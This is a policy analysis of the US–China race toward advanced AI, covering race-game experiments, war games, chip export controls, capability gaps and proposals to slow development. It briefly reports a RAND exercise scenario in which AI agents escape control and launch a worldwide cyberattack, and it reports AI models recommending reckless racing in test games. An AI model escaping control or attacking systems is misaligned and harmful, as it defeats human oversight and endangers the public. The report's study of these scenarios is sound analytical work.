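In the 10 percent version, unsafe development is the dominant strategy, and two players who both choose it do slightly better than two who both play safe. The 60 and 90 percent versions are stag hunts, but players could also mix safe and unsafe choices, which makes restraint harder to sustain. Against a rival who always played safe, a single unsafe choice in nine rounds would win the whole prize, with only a 10 percent risk of a setback even in the most dangerous version.

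### People paid little attention to the risk

Fernández Domingos and Han also built a theoretical model of the game, in which strategies that earn more spread through a population. With its standard settings, the model predicted unsafe choices 99 percent of the time at the lowest risk, 98 percent at the middle one and 2 percent at the highest. People made unsafe choices 64, 56 and 56 percent of the time. The theoretical model came close to these figures only after the researchers made payoffs matter far less and added more random behaviour.

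The researchers had wrongly predicted that people would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60. They had also expected people's general taste for risk to matter, but players who picked riskier gambles in a separate test were no more likely to choose unsafe development. Even the higher rate at 10 percent is uncertain. The researchers added that group later, and 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group and 43 percent in the 90 percent group. The difference was no longer statistically significant after they adjusted for nationality, age and sex.

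The rival's last move mattered more. The odds that a player would choose unsafe were more than twice as high if the rival had just done so. (In another analysis, which gave each pair its own baseline, the effect was weaker and fell just short of statistical significance.)

The evidence that falling behind drives people to take risks is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safe, the one behind was more likely to choose unsafe next. But this effect barely reached statistical significance, and only when the analysis included each player's first choice. Among players who had just chosen unsafe, those ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose unsafe again. Fernández Domingos and Han say they had not planned these analyses in advance, and that the results do not show what caused the players' choices.

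The payoffs help explain why so many people were reckless. A careful player who lost to a reckless one got about 5 points, and a player who suffered a setback got none, so a setback was hardly worse than losing. In the model of states A and B, disaster was ten times as bad as defeat. Even at a maximum risk of 90 percent, a player with a consistently reckless rival did slightly better by being reckless too.

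The game also does not test a shared catastrophe, because the risk fell only on the player who took it. A shared danger should in theory deter people less than a private one, as with states A and B. But people might take more care if a mistake could hurt others, and the experiment cannot show which effect would be stronger.

People playing for £2 can reveal a habit that government leaders may share, such as answering recklessness with recklessness. But how often the players took risks is a much weaker guide to how often governments would, because governments have advisers and months to think, and could lose far more.

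### AI models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that Fernández Domingos and Han co-wrote, tested seven AI models in the same game, each playing against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 17 percent of the time. The rate was 22 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. Three of Google's Gemini models chose it between 73 and 83 percent of the time. The human average was 56 percent.

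GPT-5.4-nano was close to that average, but the average did not describe a typical person, because human players ranged from almost always safe to almost always unsafe at every level of risk. When Pham and colleagues sorted the games into eleven common patterns of play, people's games appeared in all eleven, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three.

Claude Opus 5 chose unsafe in nearly every round when the risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent. Its average was 33 percent, so it probably almost never chose unsafe at 60 percent either. At each level of risk, this gives both players the best outcome in the table above. But these outcomes are easier to reach against a copy, which is likely to return any restraint, and states can't be sure that their rivals will.

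The AI models' behaviour also depended heavily on their instructions. Pham and colleagues told some models that the company's executive was cautious and others that the executive liked risk. Replacing the most cautious description with the boldest raised the rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A model's rate under one set of instructions is therefore a poor guide to its behaviour under another, and an even worse guide to how a government would behave.

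It is also unclear how well the AI models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this thoroughly only on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22 percent of the time, and expected payoffs only 17 percent. Larger models may do much better.

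### Races with three to five companies

In the version with more players, companies divide 4 points each round in proportion to their speed, and each safe company then pays a cost of 1. If *k* of *N* companies choose safe, their payoffs for the round are

safe: 4/(*k* + 1.5(*N* − *k*)) − 1

unsafe: 6/(*k* + 1.5(*N* − *k*))

With two companies, these formulas give the same payoffs as before. The prize and the risk of a setback also work as before, except that any number of companies can now tie for the lead.

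Only two AI models played this version without special instructions about risk. GPT-5-nano chose unsafe 16 percent of the time with three companies, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 83 and 87 percent. These figures don't show whether extra competitors make a race more dangerous, partly because adding companies also changes the payoffs. If every company chooses safe, each earns 1 point in a two-company race but loses 0.2 points in a five-company race.

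GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was behind. It chose the unsafe option 33 percent of the time in last place and 20 percent in the lead. When its instructions described a bold executive, the pattern reversed, to 50 percent in last place and 63 percent in the lead. Pham and colleagues suspect the reversal happened because unsafe choices move a company forward, so the most reckless players tend to become the leaders. For the same reason, it is hard to tell how being ahead or behind affected the human players.

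### Asking AI models for advice

Cobben and colleagues tested AI models as advisers on a wider range of dilemmas, drawn from a catalogue of about 1,600 AI risks compiled at MIT. An AI model, GPT-5.1, picked out 604 risks that involved several parties whose choices affected one another, matched each to the standard games it could fit, and wrote a scenario for each match. GPT-5.1 also checked the quality of the scenarios, which left 1,535, including 490 prisoner's dilemmas, 379 games of chicken and 317 stag hunts. Fifteen AI models then advised both sides in each scenario, without knowing what the other side would do.

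In one prisoner's dilemma, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or build them faster. Claude 4.5 Opus advised the minister to accept limits, while xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast advised him to build them faster. In the other prisoner's dilemmas, Claude 4.5 Opus recommended cooperation 98 percent of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 2 percent.

Across all the games, the AI models chose what was best for the two sides together 61 percent of the time. The rate was 47 percent in the prisoner's dilemmas, 57 percent in the stag hunts and 77 percent in chicken. A low score in a prisoner's dilemma may still reflect good advice to the client, because accelerating is the minister's dominant strategy if he cares only about his own country and will choose only once. The score in the stag hunts is more worrying, because neither side could gain by abandoning cooperation if it expected the other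 to cooperate.

The AI models' choices depended heavily on how Cobben and colleagues presented the dilemmas. When they added numerical payoffs to the stories in the prisoner's dilemmas and games of chicken, the AI models chose the jointly best option about 11 percentage points less often. When they removed the stories from the prisoner's dilemmas and left only the numbers, the AI models chose the selfish option 91 percent of the time. A government that reduced a real decision to a table of payoffs before asking an AI about it might therefore get more aggressive advice.

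Cobben and colleagues also tried changing the rules with six of the AI models. A trusted mediator, who privately recommended a choice to each side, raised the rate of jointly best choices by 31 percentage points. Binding contracts raised it by only 3 points overall, and they backfired in chicken, where the share of games in which neither side gave way rose from 6 percent to 38 percent. Letting the two sides exchange messages raised that share to 26 percent. Models that expected the other side to give way often pressed on, so trust could lead both sides to do so.

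### Officials and experts in war games

War games put people with relevant experience in charge of imaginary governments. In Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game about the race to advanced AI, typically four teams play technology companies and governments such as the United States and China. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the game's developers reported that the companies usually end up racing and often neglect safety internally while stressing it to governments. Governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying its AI. This resembles the preventive attack that Katzke and Futerman feared, which the simple models leave out.

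TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 former government officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator announced that this had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely.

The players chose the export ban themselves, so their choice is some evidence of what experienced people consider doing under pressure. The moderator judged that the risk of invasion was greater, and that judgement is only as reliable as the moderator's understanding of China. The players also knew that nobody would die if they were wrong, which makes it easier to choose force. The developers' reports are therefore more useful for revealing options that theorists have overlooked than for estimating how often governments would choose them.

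Other exercises have involved serving officials, but they tested how governments would handle an emergency rather than whether governments would race. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France in which 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers. The research institute RAND has run a series of American exercises called "Day After AGI". *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten of these, with 119 participants, about the accidental release of a virus designed by AI.

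One of the American exercises is relevant to how a race might turn into a war. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on a "robot insurgency" describes a worldwide cyberattack by AI agents that have escaped control. Participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or the AI itself. Two governments that already expected the worst of each other could easily mistake a loss of control for an attack and retaliate against a rival facing the same danger.

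## What the United States, China and the AI companies have done

In the Paris war game, the players acting as the US government blocked all chip exports to China within an hour. The real government has been much less consistent. Throughout 2026 it insisted that America must stay ahead of China in AI, but by May it had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 advanced AI chips to companies with Chinese ties.

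### Washington's aim of winning

The US government has kept pressing for speed since its AI Action Plan of 2025, which opened by declaring a race for global dominance. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, Trump wrote that the country led partly "because we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Three days later, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), he told the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, and complained that bureaucracy had held them back while competitors went on developing AI for military and intelligence use. Those competitors can now cite the memorandum as a reason to speed up too, which is how a security dilemma works.

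The June directives also contained some caution. The order set up a voluntary framework for assessing what frontier models can do in cyberattacks, according to Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026). GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reports that the memorandum told agencies to guard frontier models and data centres against foreign adversaries. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, saw this as a sign of a more "custodial" attitude after a period in which companies had been fairly free to do as they liked. But a voluntary test doesn't limit how fast a company may develop AI, and a government that only wanted to protect its lead would also guard its models against theft.

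Trump could have chosen restraint in September, when Dario Amodei said the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed him. A day later, in Ireland, Trump blamed such warnings on "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen". He said America was ahead of China and "frankly, I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins", according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026). He gave both reasons that can draw a state into a self-destructive race, disbelief in the danger and fear of the rival. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, adds that Trump and his allies considered the executives' concerns overblown or self-serving.

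He sounded slightly more cautious at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November. Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026) quotes him as saying AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. He still opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

Private companies pay for nearly all of the American build-up. The Defense Department's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. This count is narrower than the one behind the $5 billion estimate for 2020. The 2024 request equals about 0.3 percent of the $600 billion or more that analysts expected companies to invest in 2026. The government helps mainly by removing rules, approving data centres faster and buying AI for its own use.

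### Selling chips to a rival

Developers need tens of thousands of specialised chips to train a frontier model, and American companies design the best ones. In October 2022 the United States restricted their sale to China. Nvidia responded with a version that met the limits by exchanging data between chips more slowly. Developers still found ways to train models on it, and the government restricted that version too in 2023.

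Trump partly reversed this policy. In December 2025 he said that Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful chip though not its best, to approved Chinese customers. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made the change official. Officials had previously refused such sales by default, but now they would judge each application separately. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, including that a company could ship at most half as many chips to China as it sold to American customers for use in the United States, and that an independent US laboratory had to test the chips.

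Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had lobbied for the change for months, arguing that keeping American chipmakers out of China would help their Chinese competitors. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said in a Bureau of Industry and Security statement that the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who said Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

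In November, a committee of the House of Representatives disclosed how many chips had been approved for sale. Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) reports that chipmakers had asked to sell more than 3.4 million H200s and comparable chips to companies with Chinese ties, and that officials had approved 879,868 by 11 May. Tencent and its subsidiaries could buy 150,000 and Alibaba 75,000, although the Pentagon says both companies have ties to the Chinese military. For comparison, Amodei estimated in early 2025 that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had about 50,000 chips of various kinds.

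Many of the approved chips never reached China. Beijing restricted H200 imports because it wanted companies to use Chinese processors, and about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. In November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the H200 but did not publicly explain why.

If the American and Chinese governments were convinced that the first superintelligence would decide the whole contest between them, the United States would be unlikely to sell China the chips needed to build it, and China would be unlikely to refuse them. Both governments seem to have cared more about their own chip industries. China's refusal could still be part of a longer contest, since a country that makes its own chips is safe from American export controls.

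The US government tightened its export controls again on 16 November. The controls had covered the sale of chips but not their remote use, so Chinese companies rented computing power from data centres abroad. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that such rentals could provide a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 (Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), anyone supplying advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will give a Chinese-owned company more computing power than roughly 760 H200s provide. Officials had approved far more chips than that for direct sale. The rule also requires licences for many sales to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, because the US government fears that chips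 could reach China from there.

The rule came four days after Huang resigned. Nvidia's board was investigating his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company whose computing power Chinese firms use, according to International Business Times' *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks*. The affair exposed a quarrel inside the administration, in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained about the "leakage" of American chips and blamed the Commerce Department for acting slowly against firms such as Megaspeed. But after the rule came out, he told CNBC that "the proper chip restrictions are in place", according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026), and he expected the H200 to remain legal to sell.

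Trump suggested in the same week that China might be able to buy Nvidia's better Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced (CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*). The American policy at the end of 2026 was therefore to keep China somewhat behind while earning money from it. This policy suits a long commercial rivalry much better than a race for a decisive weapon. It may not last, because Beijing has threatened countermeasures and Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November.

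### China's plans, money and rules

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan in 2017 to reach a world-leading level in AI by 2030. The government has put large sums into the chip industry, including a 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) investment fund set up in 2024. But Chinese AI companies have much less money than their American rivals. Transformer reports that Zhipu, one of the leading Chinese developers, raised about $2 billion from investors and its share sale, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

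China's government mainly wants to get people to use AI. In its 2025 "AI+" plan, the State Council set targets of more than 70 percent uptake for AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. It wants AI in factories, hospitals, schools and public offices, partly because the population is ageing and the economy needs a boost. The National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy, has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

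China might have chosen this emphasis out of necessity. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that the strategy suits a country with strong industry but fewer advanced chips and less capital to risk. If so, having more chips might lead China to compete harder for the most capable models.

The American and Chinese armed forces are already competing over AI. Chinese military strategists see it as a way to catch up with the United States and eventually pass it, according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), and China's military has bought DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Like the American memorandum, this is good evidence of a contest over military AI but little evidence of one over superintelligence.

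China regulates AI services more strictly than the United States. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers text- or image-generating AI to the Chinese public must keep its output in line with "core socialist values". If the service could influence public opinion, the company must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithms. These rules slow the release of products, but they exempt AI that a company develops without offering it to the public. A Chinese company could therefore build a far more capable model in its laboratory without breaking the rules.

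Xi Jinping has repeatedly stressed human control of AI. When he met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said the two countries should "prevent security risks associated with AI and ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Bessent said, more specifically, that the leaders had agreed that AI should never take major military action on its own. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* notes that the official Chinese summary did not mention chip restrictions or the wider rivalry.

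China gives up little by taking Xi's position. He has not offered to limit what Chinese models can do, and a ruling party that insists on controlling everything else would want to control AI whatever it thought about the risk of extinction. His appeals for openness also suit China, since the country in second place usually has more to gain from sharing. In Shanghai in July he said that "AI development should not be a solo performance by a single country" (The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026)).

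### Is superintelligence a goal of either government?

Neither government has published a policy of building superintelligence.

Trump uses "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, as he did in Shenzhen when he called the United States "the world leader in superintelligence". Infostart's *Mesterséges intelligencia* (2026) reports that he had suggested the new name at the United Nations in September because "artificial" might make people think of something that isn't real. His officials have adopted it, and the White House said that month that Xi had agreed to it too, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. A search of American documents for a superintelligence programme will therefore also turn up papers about ordinary chips.

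The US government did not adopt the 2024 proposal for a Manhattan Project, and some of Trump's advisers have doubted that AGI is near. Sriram Krishnan, who advises the White House on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, while he was the White House's AI "czar", set a goal about market share when he defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". Transformer reports that officials under President Biden came closer to the idea of a race for AGI and restricted chips partly because they feared that whoever built AGI first would dominate permanently.

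According to Transformer, the AI+ plan does not mention AGI or superintelligence. In its five-year plan of March 2026, China promised to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but the Chinese term can also mean general-purpose AI and has less dramatic associations than AGI. More tellingly, the government has not gathered the country's computing power into one project, which it would probably have to do to build AGI at the scale American companies are attempting.

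Either government could have a secret programme, though the chips and electricity it needed would be hard to hide. The more realistic danger is that a government supports a race for superintelligence without having chosen to. OpenAI and several Chinese companies, including Alibaba, say they want to build AGI or something beyond it. If the US government removes every obstacle because it wants growth and market share, those companies will move faster towards superintelligence, whether or not anyone in the White House believes in it.

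### How large is the gap?

Published estimates of the capability gap, or how far the leader's AI is ahead of its rival's, usually put China months rather than years behind the United States. In January 2026 the research institute Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Anthropic wrote in May that American systems were "at least several months ahead" and that such estimates were uncertain.

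These figures come largely from released models, so they miss whatever companies are using internally. They also depend on tests, which can overstate the ability of a model that has learned from a better one. Anthropic accuses Chinese developers of "distillation attacks", in which they open thousands of fake accounts with an American company, collect its model's answers and train their own models on them. A model made this way may score almost as well as the original on common tests but do worse on unfamiliar work. Its developers could also be less able to make the next advance on their own.

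A gap in months is also hard to interpret when the speed of progress changes. If American developers improved their models twice as fast as before, a rival seven months behind would be missing twice as many improvements.

The gap in computing power is much wider. Anthropic cites an analysis which found that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, would produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. That comparison leaves out the American chips that Chinese companies buy, rent or smuggle. Singh reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claims DeepSeek and three other Chinese companies trained their latest models on Blackwell chips, which they cannot legally import. Anthropic thinks smuggling, rented chips and distillation keep Chinese models close to American ones, and that American models could be 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028 if the US government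 stopped all three. Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers. If its forecast is right, Chinese models should fall further behind in the year or two after the controls of November 2026.

### Why the same gap supports opposite conclusions

In early 2025, Amodei made much the same argument as Aschenbrenner for a large lead, in an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology. He imagined that the United States had a two-year lead and could perhaps spend six months of it on safety. If the two countries were level, each would have to worry both that the other's AI was unsafe and that the other country would dominate it, which would leave "no options". He therefore favoured export controls. Holding a rival back leaves a country more time for safety than staying ahead by speeding up.

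The argument depends on the size of the lead. A six-month pause would leave a country with a seven-month lead one month ahead, but would put a country with a four-month lead two months behind. Amodei accepted that this was a real problem for American lawmakers, and said opponents of AI regulation are "absolutely correct" that China will jump ahead if America slows down.

| American lead | Reason to slow down | Reason to press on |
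|---|---|---|
| Large | The leader can afford to spend part of its lead on safety (Amodei) | The leader should keep its lead (Trump) |
| Small | Both sides would gain by calling off the race (Goldstein and Salib) | The rival would overtake during a pause (opponents of regulation) |

People who want to press on and people who want to slow down therefore both have an argument, whatever the size of the gap. Better measurements will not settle the matter unless someone says in advance how large a lead would be enough. Amodei came close with his two years and six months. But in Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028, the United States leads by one to two years and no one gives up any of that lead to slow down. The lead is still growing, and democracies use the "breathing room" to set rules for AI. A large lead might also provoke the attack that Katzke and Futerman fear. The scenario leaves this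 out because Anthropic expects American superiority to deter aggression.

Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026 without waiting for such a lead. In May of that year, his company had estimated the lead at "at least several months", which might not have covered a six-month pause. He had said in 2025 that only truly compelling evidence of danger could persuade two competing superpowers to pause, and that people who wanted a pause should concentrate on finding that evidence.

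### Who spread the story of a race?

American technology companies have often invoked the race with China, including to seek government money and oppose regulation. In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that rules on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. On the day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement that read "America Must Win the AI War."

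In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that a Californian bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". In its comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal, including one to relax copyright rules. A political fund launched by OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz raised more than $100 million to support candidates who favour AI and to oppose policies that might help China. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, has collected these cases and many others.

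Nvidia says America wins by selling its chips to the world, while Anthropic says it wins by keeping the best ones from China. Both positions suit the companies' interests, since Nvidia sells chips and Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers who want them. Anthropic also objects to the word "race" because it suggests that one side can win for good. It expects a continuing contest for advantage, and it fears that China's rulers would use a lead in AI to repress people on a much larger scale. That fear is reasonable, given how they already use AI to watch and censor their citizens.

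The timing suggests that lobbying influenced policy, but Transformer cannot show how much. US officials had their own reasons to worry about China, which announced in 2017 that it meant to lead the world in AI. Transformer discloses that its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also paid for some of the policy research that Transformer says shaped Biden's approach.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who worked with Transformer's journalists on a longer study of the subject, calls the race towards a decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction", because the story could become true if enough people act on it. The stag hunt involves the same kind of self-fulfilling prediction.

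Some evidence suggests that American statements have made cooperation harder. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the AI Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant told her group that the plan's opening line about dominance made things very difficult for people in China who wanted safety rules. By September 2026, Chinese commentators distrusted even American calls for restraint. Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026) reports that experts thought Americans on both sides of the debate over slowing down wanted to hold China back. Sputnik belongs to the Russian state and took the story from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, so this is better evidence of Beijing's message than of what Chinese experts privately think. But Anthropic had given the commentators some reason for suspicion by writing that talks on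 safety would go best while the United States had a large lead.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument has a limit, because China does have military programmes and ambitious AI companies. It would be a capable rival even if the American government never spoke of a race. The critics can fairly dispute the claim that China is rushing to build a superintelligence, since there is very little evidence for it.

### The missile gap

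Americans have raced against an imaginary lead before, in the missile race that Emery-Xu and colleagues used as an example. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, which showed that its rockets were powerful enough to reach the United States. American spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, so analysts estimated how many missiles it could build instead of counting the ones it had. The air force, which wanted more missiles, gave some of the highest estimates. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

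The gap was really in America's favour. Satellites had begun to photograph the Soviet Union in August 1960, and by late 1961 American analysts had drastically cut their estimates of Soviet missiles. Kennedy's government kept building anyway, and the United States eventually deployed 1,000 missiles of one type, the Minuteman. The Soviet leaders knew they were behind and placed missiles in Cuba in 1962 partly to make up for it. Partly because of the American buildup, they then built so many at home that by about 1970 they had the lead in number of long-range land-based missiles that Americans had feared a decade earlier.

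Chinese AI is easier to assess than Soviet missiles were, because Chinese companies release their models and anyone can test them. China's intentions can't be tested this way, so Americans are more likely to misjudge what China is trying to do than what it can do. Governments can also underestimate a rival. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, several years earlier than American intelligence had thought most likely. American officials could make the same kind of mistake if they concluded from the AI+ plan that China would never try to build a superintelligence.

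### Who sets the pace?

American companies set the pace of frontier AI development. They raise the money, decide how much to spend on more capable models and choose when to release them. No government ordered them to build AGI. OpenAI and Anthropic chose to pause some of their testing in the summer of 2026, despite the race with China.

Governments have more influence over who can keep up. Chinese developers name the shortage of chips as one of their main constraints. American policy largely caused that shortage, though Beijing's own limits on imports contributed. In the United States, several heads of AI companies said in September that they wanted to go more slowly, but only a government could have bound them all at once. Trump refused to do so, and the companies went on competing. The claim that nations lead the race is therefore mostly wrong, because the companies are the ones racing,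 but the American government bears much of the responsibility for the lack of any limit on their pace.

Both governments could still take control of AI development. The clearest sign would be if they, rather than investors, began to pay for the largest data centres. Other signs would be a government gathering its country's chips and best researchers into one project, making frontier research secret, or setting a deadline for AI of a certain ability. In the United States, an order forbidding a company to slow down would be strong evidence that the state was in charge. If China let in every American chip it could get, at the expense of its own chipmakers, that would suggest its government had started to care more about speed than independence.

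## What could make rival countries slow down

A government that wanted to slow the race could slow down alone, using up some of its lead, talk to its rival, sign an agreement that inspectors can check, or threaten to sabotage a rival that tries to win. By December 2026, the American and Chinese governments had begun to talk, but neither had publicly adopted any of the other three options.

### Living off a lead

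In the model of states A and B, a state that pauses while its rival races loses unless disaster strikes first. In reality, a country that pauses while in the lead has some time before its rival catches up. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, argues that it has more time than the size of its lead suggests, because a follower makes much of its progress by copying the leader.

Suppose the leader is 10 points ahead on some scale of capability. Each month the follower gains 1 point from its own research and also copies a tenth of the remaining gap, which is another point at first. At 2 points a month it would take five months to reach the leader's present level, so it is five months behind. But if the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy, and it needs almost seven months to draw level. Gan's formula for the catch-up time is

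ln(1 + *u*)/*δ*

where *δ* is the share of the gap that the follower copies each month (0.1 here) and *u* is its progress from copying divided by its progress from its own research when the leader stops (1 here).

In Gan's main example, the follower is six months behind, gets 81 percent of its initial progress by copying, and takes 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. Gan took the six months and the 12 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and calculated the 81 percent from them, so it is not a measured figure. If Chinese developers rely more on their own research than this, the United States could pause for less time before they caught up.

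A leader can also slow down without stopping. It stays ahead as long as it advances at least as fast as the follower could through independent research. In Gan's example, the leader could cut the share of its computing power used for capability research from 50 percent to just under 1 percent without being overtaken, although its lead would shrink. If it cut the share to half a percent, the follower would overtake it after about 20 months.

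Gan calculates that a 12-month pause by the leader alone would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 29 percent, almost as low as the 27 percent he finds if both countries pause. This apparently strong case for slowing down alone depends on the assumption that the first country to finish also removes the danger from the other's AI, perhaps by using its own AI as a defence. Without that assumption, pausing achieves far less. For a two-year pause by both countries, the chance of catastrophe is 7 percent with the assumption and 79 percent without it.

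The timing of a slowdown matters too. A legal ceiling on each month's risk would slow the leader most late in the race, when its AI is most powerful. The follower could then catch up while both had very dangerous systems. Gan finds that such a ceiling would make the leader's own AI less likely to cause a catastrophe but would raise the overall risk to the world.

### Companies that ask for a brake

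Many AI company employees want help to slow AI development. On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked Washington to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed" to control the pace of automated AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Anthropic co-founders Dario Amodei, Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark signed it. The statement soon had 1,224 signatories, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

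*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) explains that the signatories wanted the means to slow down if that ever became necessary. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown, which made signing easier for executives with products to sell. They also acknowledged that no company was in a position to slow down alone. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped with the wording and that he had talked to White House officials about the need for pacing (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

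Amodei went further in "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay of 12 September. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, companies would coordinate the pace of progress, and countries would cooperate. Anthropic committed to outside evaluators whatever its competitors did, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat.

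The companies could adopt the first step quickly because evaluators need not reduce their lead much. Coordinating their pace is harder because American competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to restrict what they produce. Companies might therefore need the government's permission, and Trump had already rejected a slowdown. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) reports Amodei's view that democracies can slow down only as far as they still feel safely ahead of China. He also thought the more ambitious kinds of global agreement were unlikely, though they would do most to remove this limit.

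On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. The accord doesn't limit the speed of AI development, but auditors who know what a company has trained could later make an agreement with China easier to check.

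Some steps require so little sacrifice that one company or country could take them alone. *Who Can Say No?* proposes that a company publish who inside it has the power to stop a project, without revealing what its AI can do or promising to slow down. Rendall and colleagues point out that one country's safety research could make every country's AI safer. A country that was ahead could publish such research and keep most of its lead, although some methods that make AI more obedient also make it more useful, so sharing them could help rivals catch up. These steps could make a race less dangerous, but they would not slow it.

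### Talking to a rival

Talks can change what a state expects its rival to do, though not what it gains by racing. In the stag hunt between A and B, A does better to pause if it thinks B is more than 35 percent likely to pause. If talks raised A's estimate from 30 to 40 percent, A should pause instead of racing. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same talks would make no difference, because A does better to race whatever it expects B to do.

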